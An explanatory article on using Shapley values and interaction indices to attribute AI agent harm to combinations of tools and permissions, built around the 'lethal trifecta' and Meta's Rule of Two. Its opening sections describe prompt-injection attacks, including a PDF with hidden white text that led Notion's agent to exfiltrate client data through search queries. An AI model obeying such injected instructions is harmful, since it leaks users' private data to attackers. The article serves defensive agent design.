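# Attributing agent harm to combinations of capabilities with cooperative game theory

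## Agent harm as a cooperative game

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task over several steps. It might search the web, read a company's files, run code or answer email. Here, a capability is anything an agent can do or reach that an experimenter can switch on or off, such as a tool, a permission or a memory module. The agent's language model, called its host model, selects which of the available capabilities to use.

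Some harms require only one capability. For example, an agent with permission to delete files can delete the wrong ones. Other harms require several capabilities together, which makes it hard to attribute them to any one capability. Suppose an agent leaks customer records. It had access to the customer database, it could send email, and it had read a stranger's message with instructions to leak the records. Removing any one of these would have prevented the leak, so there is no more reason to attribute it to the email tool than to the database.

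Cooperative game theory studies how to divide what a group produces among its members. In an analysis of agent harm, the members are the agent's capabilities and the product is the harm. The theory's best-known tool, the Shapley value, divides the harm among individual capabilities. Interaction indices also assign parts of it to pairs, triples and larger sets.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

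*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the standard example of a harm that requires a combination of capabilities. It names three that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The danger comes from prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. The model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens, and cannot reliably tell which instructions came from the user. An attacker can therefore email an assistant and ask it to forward the user's password-reset messages. The assistant reads the email (untrusted content), finds the messages (private data) and forwards them (external communication).

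An agent can send data out through a tool that doesn't appear to be made for that, such as a search tool. Willison (2025) describes Abi Raghuram's demonstration of such an attack on the AI agent in Notion, a workplace document service. A PDF contained instructions, in white text on a white background, to collect client names and revenues, put them into a web address and pass that address to the search tool. The attacker's server would log the request, including the data.

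Willison recommends removing one of the three capabilities, usually the outgoing channel, because filters that catch most attacks still let a determined attacker through. In an October 2025 paper that Willison (2025) discusses in *Prompt injection*, Nasr, Carlini and others tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt their methods, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) applies the same analysis to OpenClaw, an agent with hundreds of thousands of deployments, and describes the weakness as structural, meaning that better prompts alone cannot fully fix it.

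Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, turned the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously. It needs supervision, such as a human who approves its actions.

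Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email instructs it to send the inbox's private contents to the attacker. Removing any one property stops the attack. Without A, the bot processes email only from trusted senders, so the malicious text never reaches the host model. Without B, it runs in something like a test environment, with no private data to steal. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients, or only after a human has checked the draft. Meta acknowledges that a user may approve a warning without reading it, and that the rule does not cover an agent's ordinary mistakes.

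Willison liked the rule, mainly because "change state" covers damage other than data theft. But he objected that Meta's diagram originally marked every overlap of two properties as "safe". He argued that an agent with untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state can do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that do not matter much, as in a tight sandbox. Meta then relabelled the overlaps "lower risk".

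Willison attributes some of the harm to the pair alone and more to the addition of access to sensitive systems, whereas Ayzenberg holds that serious harm needs all three capabilities. Ayzenberg's claim is partly true by definition, because B now includes any system whose alteration would be serious.

The same ambiguity appears in working permission schemes. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a filter meant to make the trifecta impossible, but its sample policy forbids a pair of capabilities. An agent that can read the database may not also send external email or make web requests. When both permissions appear, the filter removes the external one. This is stricter than preventing the trifecta requires, because it also stops an agent that reads the database and emails a report but never reads untrusted text. Whether the extra strictness is worthwhile depends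 on how many such agents there are.

### Data theft as a game

A cooperative game consists of a finite set of players, N, and a value function, v, that assigns a number to every subset of N. Here each player is one capability. A coalition, S, is a set of capabilities switched on together with the rest off, and v(S) is the harm measured in that configuration, usually the share of runs that end in harm. With n capabilities there are 2^n coalitions, including the empty one, ∅, and the full one, N.

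An email tool can be a "player" in a cooperative game because the mathematics does not require players to bargain or want anything. Dehez and Ferey (2012), in *How to share joint liability*, had already used such games to divide a damage among several wrongdoers who had jointly caused it, and a companion paper, *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, applied the method to tort law. Courts divide damage to decide what each wrongdoer owes, and a division that is fair for that purpose does not necessarily show a developer which capabilities to switch off.

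For the trifecta, write P for reading private data, U for reading untrusted text and O for sending data out. In the data-theft example, harm occurs exactly when all three are on:

v({P, U, O}) = 1, and v(S) = 0 for the other seven coalitions.

This is an idealisation, because a real host model follows injected instructions in only some runs. A measured v({P, U, O}) might be 0.4, and every number below would then shrink in proportion. The idealised game is a unanimity game, meaning that the outcome is 1 if a coalition contains every member of some required set R, and 0 otherwise. Gevaert and Saeys (2024) explain in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* that every other game is a weighted sum of unanimity games.

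Textbooks usually require v(∅) = 0, but an agent may still do some harm with every tested capability off. In that case, one subtracts v(∅) from every value and divides up only the excess. A coalition is also a set, so it doesn't record when each capability was on. Meta's rule allows an agent to browse the open web and then go through a one-way switch that removes its ability to communicate before it touches internal systems. No single coalition describes that session, so an experimenter would have to fix the capabilities for a whole run or treat the switch itself as something to test.

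### The Shapley value

The marginal contribution of capability i to a coalition S is the harm that i adds on joining it, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This usually depends on what is already in S. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, handles this by averaging. Imagine switching the capabilities on one at a time, in every possible order, and noting each time how much the harm rises when i comes on. The average over all n! orders is i's Shapley value:

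φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that lacks i, and |S| is the number of capabilities in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The three capabilities in the data-theft example can be turned on in six orders. Harm jumps from 0 to 1 when the last capability is turned on, whichever it is, and each capability is last in two of the six orders, so each gets a share of 1/3. The formula gives the same value. For P, the coalitions ∅, {U}, {O} and {U, O} have weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and P adds harm only to {U, O}. So φ(P) = 1/3, and by the same reasoning φ(U) = φ(O) = 1/3.

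Shapley values add up to the harm of the full coalition, while a simpler score, the mean harm over all the coalitions that include a capability, generally does not. Gevaert and Saeys try the simpler score on a three-player game in which the full coalition is worth 8. The scores are 4.25, 5 and 6, which add up to almost twice that. The player with 4.25 adds exactly 1 to every coalition it joins, and the rest of its score comes from the contributions of other players. The Shapley values in that game are 1, 2.5 and 4.5, which add up to 8.

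Four axioms rule out such results. In the form that *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) gives them, they are:

- Efficiency. The values of all players add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Missingness, also known as the null-player axiom. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S without i, then φᵢ = 0.
- Symmetry. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
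- Linearity. If v is the sum of two value functions, each player's value is the sum of its values in the two; multiplying v by a constant multiplies the values by the same constant.

Because Shapley values are linear, a developer can average them over fifty tasks and get the same answer as computing them from the average harm.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. In the unanimity game for a set R, players outside R never change the outcome, so missingness gives them 0. Players inside R are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal values, and efficiency makes those values add up to 1, so each player gets 1/|R|. Since every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, linearity then determines the values in every game. The data-theft example is the unanimity game with |R| = 3, so any rule that satisfies the axioms must assign 1/3 to each capability.

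Equal Shapley values can hide differences in how capabilities cause harm. Suppose a second agent's test runs fall into three equal groups. In the first, access to private data alone causes harm. In the second, reading untrusted text does, and in the third, sending messages does. No run needs two capabilities, so v(S) = |S|/3. Adding any capability raises v by 1/3, whichever others are already present, so each Shapley value is again 1/3.

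The two agents call for different treatment, because switching off outgoing messages removes all of the harm from the first but only a third of it from the second. A developer who saw only the Shapley values could not tell which agent they were testing. The same weakness appears when Shapley values are used to explain a machine-learning model by dividing its prediction among input features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives an example of a non-additive model in which each of d features receives exactly 1/d of the output, whatever the feature's own value. In these cases the Shapley value is working as defined, giving one number per player. The agents differ in how their players combine, which is what interaction indices measure.

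### Discrete derivatives and Harsanyi dividends

The building block for every such index is the discrete derivative, which extends the marginal contribution from one player to several. For one player it is the marginal contribution itself:

Δᵢ v(T) = v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T).

For two players it is the change in i's marginal contribution when j comes on:

Δᵢⱼ v(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

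A positive result means that i and j together add more harm to T than their separate contributions would predict, and a negative one means that they add less. For three players, it is the change in the pair's derivative when k comes on:

Δᵢⱼₖ v(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j, k}) − v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i, k}) − v(T ∪ {j, k}) + v(T ∪ {i}) + v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T ∪ {k}) − v(T).

In each case, the coalition T contains none of the players in question. The pattern continues for larger sets, with signs alternating by the number of missing players.

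The derivative depends heavily on the choice of T. In the data-theft example, the derivative of the pair P and O is 0 when T is empty, because an agent that can read private data and send messages but never reads a stranger's text leaks nothing. When T = {U}, the derivative is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. So the company policy that forbids combining database access with external email targets a real interaction, provided that untrusted text is always present. It nearly always is for an agent that reads its own users' email or browses the web.

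Measuring every set from the empty coalition removes the dependence on T. The result is the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi:

d(S) = Δ_S v(∅) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S.

The dividend d(S) is the harm that appears when every capability in S is on and that no smaller subset of S accounts for. The value v(S) is the sum of d(T) over all subsets T of S, so the dividends and the value function contain the same information. The dividends for the two agents are as follows.

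| Coalition | v, data theft | v, three separate harms | Dividend, data theft | Dividend, three separate harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {P} | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| {U} | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| {O} | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| {P, U} | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| {P, O} | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| {U, O} | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| {P, U, O} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The dividends distinguish the two agents that looked identical. In the data-theft example, each capability alone and each pair has a dividend of 0, and the triple has a dividend of 1. In the other agent, all of the harm comes from individual capabilities.

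The table also shows why the Shapley values agreed. A player's Shapley value is the sum of its equal shares of the dividends of every set it belongs to (*Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, 2023). A triple's dividend of 1 therefore adds 1/3 to each member's value, the same amount that a single dividend of 1/3 would add.

Willison's objection can be expressed numerically in this notation. Let O cover changes of state as well as outgoing messages, let P cover sensitive systems, and let v count any damage, not just theft. Suppose an experiment found v({U, O}) = 0.4 and v({P, U, O}) = 1, with no harm from the other coalitions. The dividend would be 0.4 for the pair {U, O} and 0.6 for the triple, and the Shapley values would be 0.2 for P and 0.4 each for U and O. If Ayzenberg is right that an agent without B can't touch anything important, the measured v({U, O}) should be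 close to 0. These figures are invented, but a test of real agents could measure v({U, O}).

For three capabilities, a different average of single players' contributions can to some extent replace an analysis of pairs and triples. The Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every coalition that a player could join, is 1/4 for each capability in the data-theft example and 1/3 for each in the agent with separate harms. It distinguishes the two cases but is not efficient, since the values in the data-theft example sum to 3/4 rather than 1.

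This escape no longer works with four or more capabilities. *What Semivalues Cannot See* (2026) studies semivalues, the family of averages whose weights depend only on a coalition's size, which includes the Shapley and Banzhaf values. Together, all the semivalues determine only the total of the dividends that involve each player at each set size. Suppose an agent can read files, browse the web, run commands and send email. In half of the test runs, harm needs file access and email, and in the other half it needs browsing and commands. If harm instead needed file access and commands in one half and browsing and email in the other, every capability would still belong to one harmful pair of the same weight. All semivalues would therefore stay the same, with each Shapley value at 1/4. But a ban on combining file access with email would halve the harm in the first case and have no effect in the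 second.

### Order and efficiency

An interaction index assigns a number to each set of players up to a chosen size, called the index's order. The order of a set is the number of players in it, so a pair has order 2. The Shapley value is an index of order 1, and the Harsanyi dividends, reported for every set, are an index of order n.

Efficiency still applies, but the numbers for all the reported sets, not just for single players, must now add up to v(N) − v(∅). This would be odd in classical game theory, where, as Gevaert and Saeys point out, it makes no sense to pay two players individually and then again as a pair. But to explain a measured quantity, we want separate entries for a capability's own effect and its joint effects, and efficiency guarantees that the entries account for all of the harm and count none of it twice.

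The full set of dividends is efficient but has 2^n − 1 entries for n capabilities, or 1,023 for an agent with ten, so a developer will usually prefer to stop at pairs. In the data-theft example, the dividends up to order 2 are all 0, so a report that left out the triple would show no harm for an agent that leaks data every time. An efficient index of order 2 has to distribute the triple's dividend of 1 among the single capabilities and the pairs. Several competing methods differ in whether they do this, including those of *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) and *Faith-Shap* (2022), and the functional ANOVA from statistics.

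## What counts as a capability and what counts as harm

Every index needs a list of players and a value function. The data-theft example specified both, but an experimenter studying a real agent has to choose them, and different choices give different attributions for the same agent.

### Tools and permissions

Tools and permissions are the easiest players to work with. An experimenter can leave a tool out of the list the host model receives, or revoke a permission, without retraining the model or rewriting the agent. A developer can also change tools and permissions afterwards.

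Using tools as the players can lead to different conclusions than using permissions. Many email tools both read the inbox and send messages. An inbox contains private messages and messages from strangers, so such a tool supplies all three parts of the trifecta by itself. If the players are tools, v({email}) = 1 and all the harm is attributed to one player, but if they are "read private mail", "read strangers' mail" and "send mail", the same harm is a pure three-way interaction. The order of an interaction therefore depends on how the experimenter divides the agent into players.

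*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) treats an agent's tools as the players. For a given prompt, it runs the agent with different subsets of its tools and compares each response with the agent's response when it has all of them. The value v(S) of a subset S is the similarity between the two responses, computed from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The experiments used GPT-4o-mini and eight working tools from API-Bank, a benchmark for tool use. The method tests every subset that leaves out exactly one tool and a random half of the other subsets, so eight tools require about 130 runs instead of 256.

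The scores were fairly stable. Over three repetitions on nine prompts, the mean similarity between the sets of Shapley values was 0.945 (1 would mean identical proportions). In another test, Horovicz added four irrelevant tools, such as an alarm and a music player, to three relevant ones. The expected tool for each prompt scored 0.53 on average, compared with 0.07 for the irrelevant ones, and it scored highest on six of the seven prompts.

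As a validity check, Horovicz removed the highest-scoring tool, which lowered the similarity by 0.67 on average, and then the lowest-scoring one, which lowered it by 0.05. This check is not very independent of the scores, because the drop from removing tool i, v(N) − v(N \ {i}), is one of the marginal contributions in i's Shapley value, with a weight of 1/n. When there are few tools, this weight is large, so a high score partly reflects a large drop.

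AgentSHAP did not measure harm, and its value function, a similarity score, could miss it. Suppose an assistant summarises an inbox correctly but also forwards the password-reset messages to an attacker. The summary might read the same without the sending tool, in which case that tool would score close to 0. A developer could fix this by replacing the similarity score with a test for theft and keeping the rest of the method. Horovicz did not report interactions between tools, but suggested pairwise and higher-order indices as an extension.

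### Modules and trained skills

Some researchers divide an agent by function instead. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) treated planning, reasoning, action and reflection as four players and measured task success for all 16 combinations on more than 1,500 tasks. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) describes a full factorial experiment on five such modules. A module usually consists of prompts and code around the host model, so an experimenter can remove it. But it is harder to separate from the host model than a tool is, because a model without a planning module may still plan. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, turning a module "off" means running it on a weaker model.

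An experimenter can't simply switch off a trained skill, because a model that has learned both to reason and to write search queries uses the same parameters for both. Testing it without one of the skills means training another model. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, using a method they call Capability Effect Attribution. They trained question-answering agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and controlled which tokens could update the parameters. This produced four models: the untrained base model, one trained only on its reasoning tokens, one trained only on its tool-use tokens, and one trained on both. They made two more variants by having one model write the reasoning and another write the searches.

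Each of the six variants answered each question 50 times. Li and colleagues converted the share of correct answers, s, to a logit, z = ln(s / (1 − s)), and solved six equations per question for six unknowns: the effects of the base model, tool use and reasoning, and the three pairwise terms. The term for reasoning and tool use needs only four of the variants:

λ = z(both) − z(reasoning only) − z(tool use only) + z(base).

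This is the pair's discrete derivative, measured from the base model on the logit scale. Li and colleagues assume the three-way term is close to zero. They cannot test this with their data, because every variant includes the base model, and any three-way effect would be included in λ.

The pairwise terms also don't fit the cooperative game of the previous section, where v(S) must depend only on the set of skills S. They represent joint training rather than the presence of two skills. The model trained on tool use and the variant that borrows its searches both combine the base model with the tool-use skill, but they can perform differently.

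In tests with three host models and several datasets, λ was negative on most questions, meaning that the two skills trained together added less than their separate gains predicted. The negative values were concentrated on questions that the specialised models already answered well, where the logit scale may exaggerate the effect. If the base model gets 25 of 50 answers right and each specialised model gets 48, the additive prediction for the joint model is about 99.8%, and 50 answers are too few to tell that apart from 98%. Li and colleagues smooth the counts because a perfect score has an infinite logit. Depending on the smoothing, a joint model that gets all 50 answers right could still be counted as showing interference.

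Their follow-up experiment is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on the logits. They trained a model with separate sets of added parameters for reasoning and for tool use. With a 3-billion-parameter host model, average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 0.336 to 0.399. A single shared set of the same total size performed about as well as ordinary joint training, so the extra parameters don't explain the gain. The skills do seem to compete, though the size of λ on a given question is doubtful.

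Li and colleagues did report interactions, but for correctness and not for harm.

### Measuring harm

An agent can complete its task correctly while leaking data, and it can fail without hurting anyone, so a correctness score doesn't measure harm. The share of runs that end in harm is a simple alternative, but it treats every harmful run alike. Suppose an agent leaks records in 1% of runs, costing $10,000 each time, and deletes the wrong file in 10% of runs, costing $100 each time. The deletions count for ten times as much as the leaks if harm is measured by share of runs, but only a tenth as much if it is measured by expected cost, which is $10 per run for deletions and $100 for leaks. Because Shapley values are linear, an analyst can compute an attribution for each type of harm and decide on the weights later.

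Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, came closer to measuring harm than Horovicz or Li and colleagues did. They simulated an economy, a stock market and a social network, each with 10 or 20 language-model agents. They counted an event as extreme when a risk score passed a threshold that experts had chosen. In the economy and the market, the score tracked how far inflation or returns departed from a simple forecast. In the social network, it was the variance of the agents' opinions.

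The players were single actions, such as one agent's trade at one time step. To find v(S), Tang and colleagues replayed the run with the actions in S and replaced each of the others with a safe action, such as holding the current portfolio. They then subtracted the risk score of a run with only safe actions from the replay's risk score. The value therefore measures the amount of risk, not just whether the event occurred. A typical run contained several hundred actions, so they estimated the Shapley values from 1,000 random orders.

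Tang and colleagues checked the values by replacing the highest-scoring actions with safe ones. In the simulated economy with GPT-4o mini, replacing the top three actions cut the risk by 36%, and replacing the top ten cut it by 45%. When the actions were chosen at random, replacing three raised the risk by 4% and replacing ten cut it by 8%. Across all simulations, models and set sizes, choosing actions by Shapley value beat four other methods in 24 of 30 comparisons. But with Qwen-Plus in the same economy, replacing the top three actions raised the risk by 32%, although every other method did worse. Interactions between the actions may explain this, because a Shapley value averages over many coalitions and may not predict the effect of replacing three particular actions together. Tang and colleagues reported no interaction terms that could settle the question.

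### One incident or many runs

Tang and colleagues explained particular runs that had each ended in an extreme event. This is incident attribution, where an investigator replays a recorded run with parts changed. In average attribution, the investigator instead does many new runs of the agent in each configuration and divides up the average harm.

The players in an incident are often steps of the run. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) keeps the recorded action at every step in S and lets the host model decide the other steps again. The value v(S) is the share of these reruns that end badly. Shah tested the method on synthetic models with known causes. In one of them, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. If a step goes wrong with probability q when the model decides it again, then v is 1 when both recorded steps are kept, q when one is kept, and q² when neither is. In Shah's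 test q was 0.3, so the Shapley values divide 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 equally between the two steps, which gives each exactly 0.455. The method estimated 0.44 and 0.45.

Changing one step at a time would have given each step 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, for a total of 1.4, which exceeds the amount to be divided. Harsanyi dividends give more detail than either calculation, assigning 0.21 to each step alone and 0.49 to the pair.

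Other investigators look for the text that led to an action. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) show the host model a run's history piece by piece and record how much each piece raises the log-probability of the action in question. This measures each piece's marginal contribution in chronological order only, whereas a Shapley value would average over all orders. In one of their eight constructed cases, a financial assistant told to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair, and the highest-scoring piece was the user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had paid for itself. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) presents a benchmark of such cases, including one where an instruction stored in memory caused a later disclosure.

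The correct attribution for one incident can differ a lot from the average over many runs. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 100 test runs end in harm. In eight, the agent emails the wrong person, which requires only the ability to send data out (O). The other two are data thefts that require O, P and U together. Averaged over all 100 runs, the Shapley value is 0.08 + 0.02/3, or about 0.087, for O and about 0.007 each for P and U. An investigator who replays one of the thefts will find 1/3 for each capability. Both results are right, but only the average shows that most of the harm requires O alone.

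Incident files also leave out harm that was prevented. Suppose the agent in the data-theft example gets a scanner that blocks nine thefts out of ten. Averaged over many runs, adding the scanner to the other three capabilities reduces harm from 1 to 0.1, and the scanner's Shapley value is negative. But an incident file contains only the thefts that the scanner missed. Replaying one of these without the scanner changes nothing, so the scanner's Shapley value there is 0, and a developer who relied on incidents might conclude that it was useless. Replaying every run, including the harmless ones, with chance events held fixed across configurations would recover the average attribution, again because Shapley values are linear.

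Some incidents are mostly bad luck. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) gave agents simulated office work for an online shop and collected 124 clear failures. When the agents tried the same tasks again, only 78 of the failures counted as systematic, meaning that the agent failed at least two out of three attempts. In the other 46, a rerun with no change would probably have looked like a successful repair. Canale and Soulis therefore compare each repair with a placebo, in which they replay the agent's original action and let the agent continue.

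The replay also has to be accurate. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored 24 saved states of a test environment where tools failed at random, and continued each with a fixed script instead of a language model. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. The final score was the same in all cases, so this error would not have distorted an attribution of the final outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether this holds when a language model chooses the actions.

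### How the list of players changes the answer

In the data-theft example, O stands for every way of sending data out. Suppose the agent has two, email (E) and web requests (W). An experimenter might reasonably list them as separate tools, which makes P, U, E and W the four players. Harm now occurs when P, U and at least one of E and W are on.

Four players can join in 24 orders. Email completes the theft only if it comes third, after P and U, with web requests last. That happens in 2 of the 24 orders, so φ(E) = 1/12, and by symmetry φ(W) = 1/12. P and U split the remaining 10/12 and get 5/12 each. Communication's total share has fallen from 1/3 to 1/6, though the agent is the same.

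With more channels the share keeps falling. A channel completes the theft only when P and U have both come before every channel, and with k channels the probability of that is

2 / ((k + 1)(k + 2)).

The channels' combined Shapley value is 1/10 for three channels and 1/66 for ten. These low values correctly reflect that removing email achieves nothing while web requests still work. But they are misleading about communication as a whole, because switching off all ten channels would prevent every theft. An agent can easily have this many channels if, as in the Notion attack, even a search tool can carry data out.

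Interaction indices have the same problem. With one channel, the only non-zero Harsanyi dividend is 1, for {P, U, O}. With two, the non-zero dividends are 1 for {P, U, E}, 1 for {P, U, W} and −1 for all four players. The negative dividend corrects for counting the same theft twice, but a reader could mistake it for a protective effect.

Leaving out a player also changes the attribution. If the experimenter never switches off an agent's access to untrusted text, only P and O are players. Each gets 1/2 of the harm, and untrusted text gets none, even though the harm could not occur without it.

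*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) measured the effect of such an omission in dollars, using a simulated payment system in which messages between components could arrive late, twice or not at all. In 365 test episodes, faults that Sharma had planted in the messages caused the loss. An analysis that could vary only the agent's decisions wrongly attributed the loss to the agent in every episode, for a total of $114,383.40. Correcting those decisions recovered none of the avoidable loss, while repairing the right messages recovered all of it. Sharma points out that the error was inevitable, because an analysis cannot identify a cause that is not among its variables. Only the amounts are experimental findings, and they come from scripted agents, not language models. The messages also interacted in 27.8% of episodes, where the effects of repairing them one at a time did not add up to the effect of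 repairing them together.

A biased selection of players can make attributions misleading even when there are many players. In *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026), Tang, Mei and colleagues applied a relative of the Shapley value to 1.67 million accounts on the social network Bluesky. For one measure, the variance of a score for reach and activity, the 1% of accounts with the most followers received 9.7% of the attribution. In panels of 100 accounts drawn from the most visible users, the same top group received 78.3%. This was partly because the panels contained a higher proportion of top accounts. The small panel size did not cause the increase, since the group received 7.4% in random panels of 100.

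### Grouping players

The usual reply to the channel-splitting problem is to treat email and web requests as one group. In the simplest version, the group is a single player. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) formally defines the value of a set of groups as v of all their members together. In the data-theft example, this restores the original game, in which communication gets 1/3.

The result generally differs from the sum of the members' separate Shapley values, as *groupShapley* (2021) notes. Here that sum is 1/6. In the extreme-events study, Tang and colleagues calculated each agent's share of the risk by adding up the values of its actions. The shares could have been different if they had treated each agent as a single player.

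Merging players into one hides how much each member contributes. The Owen value keeps this information. As *Shapley Sets* (2023) describes, the groups first play a game among themselves and receive Shapley values, and then the members of each group divide that group's value in a second game. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) recommends the Owen value over a merged player when several signals belong to one source of evidence but their separate contributions still matter. The results for the agent with two channels are as follows.

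| Capability | Shapley value, one channel | Shapley value, two channels | Owen value, channels grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading private data | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/3 |
| Reading untrusted text | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/3 |
| Email | – | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| Web requests | – | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| All communication | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Grouping makes the answer independent of how many channels the experimenter lists, but the experimenter still has to choose the groups. A web search tool brings in untrusted text and can also carry data out in its queries, so it could go in either group, but these methods require each player to belong to only one. Splitting the tool into "send query" and "read results" doesn't help much, because an agent can't read results without sending a query.

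The data can't settle the matter either. Some methods for explaining machine-learning models group correlated input features, but a full factorial experiment has no correlations to use, because every capability is on in half of the configurations, independently of the others. Grouping capabilities that interact would put P, U and O in one group, which would be assigned all of the harm, and the developer would learn nothing.

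It is more useful to group capabilities by what the developer could change. If the developer is considering a ban on all outgoing messages, email and web requests should count as one capability, but if it can only remove the email tool, they should count as two. An experiment that treats them as separate can serve both purposes, because it covers every configuration the grouped game needs. However, it requires 16 configurations for the four separate capabilities, compared with 8 when the two channels are merged.

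## What it means for two capabilities to interact

The smallest experiment that can detect an interaction tests two capabilities, A and B, in four configurations: neither on, A alone, B alone, and both. The pair interaction is

I(A, B) = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅),

where v(AB) is short for v({A, B}). This is the pair's Harsanyi dividend, the joint effect of the two capabilities minus the sum of their separate effects.

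*A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (2026) uses common names for the results: synergy if the number is positive, redundancy if it is negative, and independence if it is zero. The names suggest mechanisms, but different mechanisms can produce the same number.

### Synergy and redundancy

In pure synergy, harm occurs only when both capabilities are on. For example, access to private data and the ability to send messages have an interaction of +1 in an agent that always reads untrusted text.

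In pure redundancy, either capability alone is enough. Suppose the agent always reads both private data and untrusted text, and the experimenter switches email and web requests on and off. Either channel can carry the data out, so the rate is 0 with neither channel and 1 with one or both. The interaction is therefore I = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

Each capability has a Shapley value of 1/2 in both cases, but a developer can stop the harm in the synergy case by removing either capability, while in the redundancy case they have to remove both.

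Real agents usually show a mixture. Imagine repeating one run in all four configurations with every chance event held fixed, so that the run either ends in harm or doesn't in each. If neither capability ever prevents harm, there are six kinds of run:

| Kind of run | Neither | A | B | Both | Contribution to I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never harmful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always harmful | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
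| Harmful whenever A is on | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful whenever B is on | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful only with both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Harmful with either | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The measured interaction is therefore the share of runs in which harm needs both capabilities minus the share in which either alone is enough. A result of zero can occur when there are no runs of either kind, or when each kind makes up, for example, 30% of runs. In the second case, the harm rate would be 0 with neither capability, 0.3 with A or B alone, and 0.6 with both. The rates would be the same if A and B caused harm in separate runs.

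Epidemiologists have the same problem when they study two causes of a disease. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) explain that if neither cause ever protects anyone, a positive result shows that some people would fall ill only if exposed to both. When that assumption may not hold, they recommend a stricter test, v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) > 0, which leaves out v(∅).

The assumption often fails for agents, because developers add some capabilities to prevent harm. Suppose an agent with neither capability leaks data in every run, B is a scanner that stops the leak, and A is a messaging tool that the scanner doesn't cover. The leak rates are 1 with neither, 1 with A, 0 with B and 1 with both. Then I = 1 − 1 − 0 + 1 = +1, the same as in pure synergy, although the agent leaks without either capability. The stricter test gives 1 − 1 − 0 = 0, so it doesn't count this case as synergy.

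A safeguard can also make the interaction negative. If an email tool leads to leaks in 50% of runs and adding a scanner reduces this to 5%, the interaction is 0.05 − 0.5 − 0 + 0 = −0.45. This is not redundancy, because the scanner causes no leaks that the email tool could duplicate. The rates show the difference, since v(AB) is far below v(A).

Even two unrelated faults can give a negative result. Suppose A leads an agent to delete the wrong file in 30% of runs, and B independently leads it to leak data in 40%. With both on, 58% of runs contain at least one harm, so I = −12 percentage points, because a run with two harms counts only once. An analyst who scores deletions and leaks separately will find no interaction in either. *Missing and spurious interaction in additive, multiplicative and odds ratio models* (2017) shows that I can also be zero when there is a real joint cause. In this example,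 that would happen if A and B together had an additional way of causing harm that independently affected about 29% of runs, which would raise the combined rate to 70%, the sum of 30% and 40%.

### Differences or ratios

Whether two capabilities interact can also depend on the scale. Suppose an agent causes harm in 1% of runs with neither capability, 2% with A, 5% with B and 10% with both. The interaction is 10 − 2 − 5 + 1 = +4 percentage points. But A doubles the harm rate, B multiplies it by five, and the two together multiply it by ten. The ratio measure of interaction is

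v(AB) × v(∅) / (v(A) × v(B)) = (10 × 1) / (2 × 5) = 1,

and a value of 1 means no interaction.

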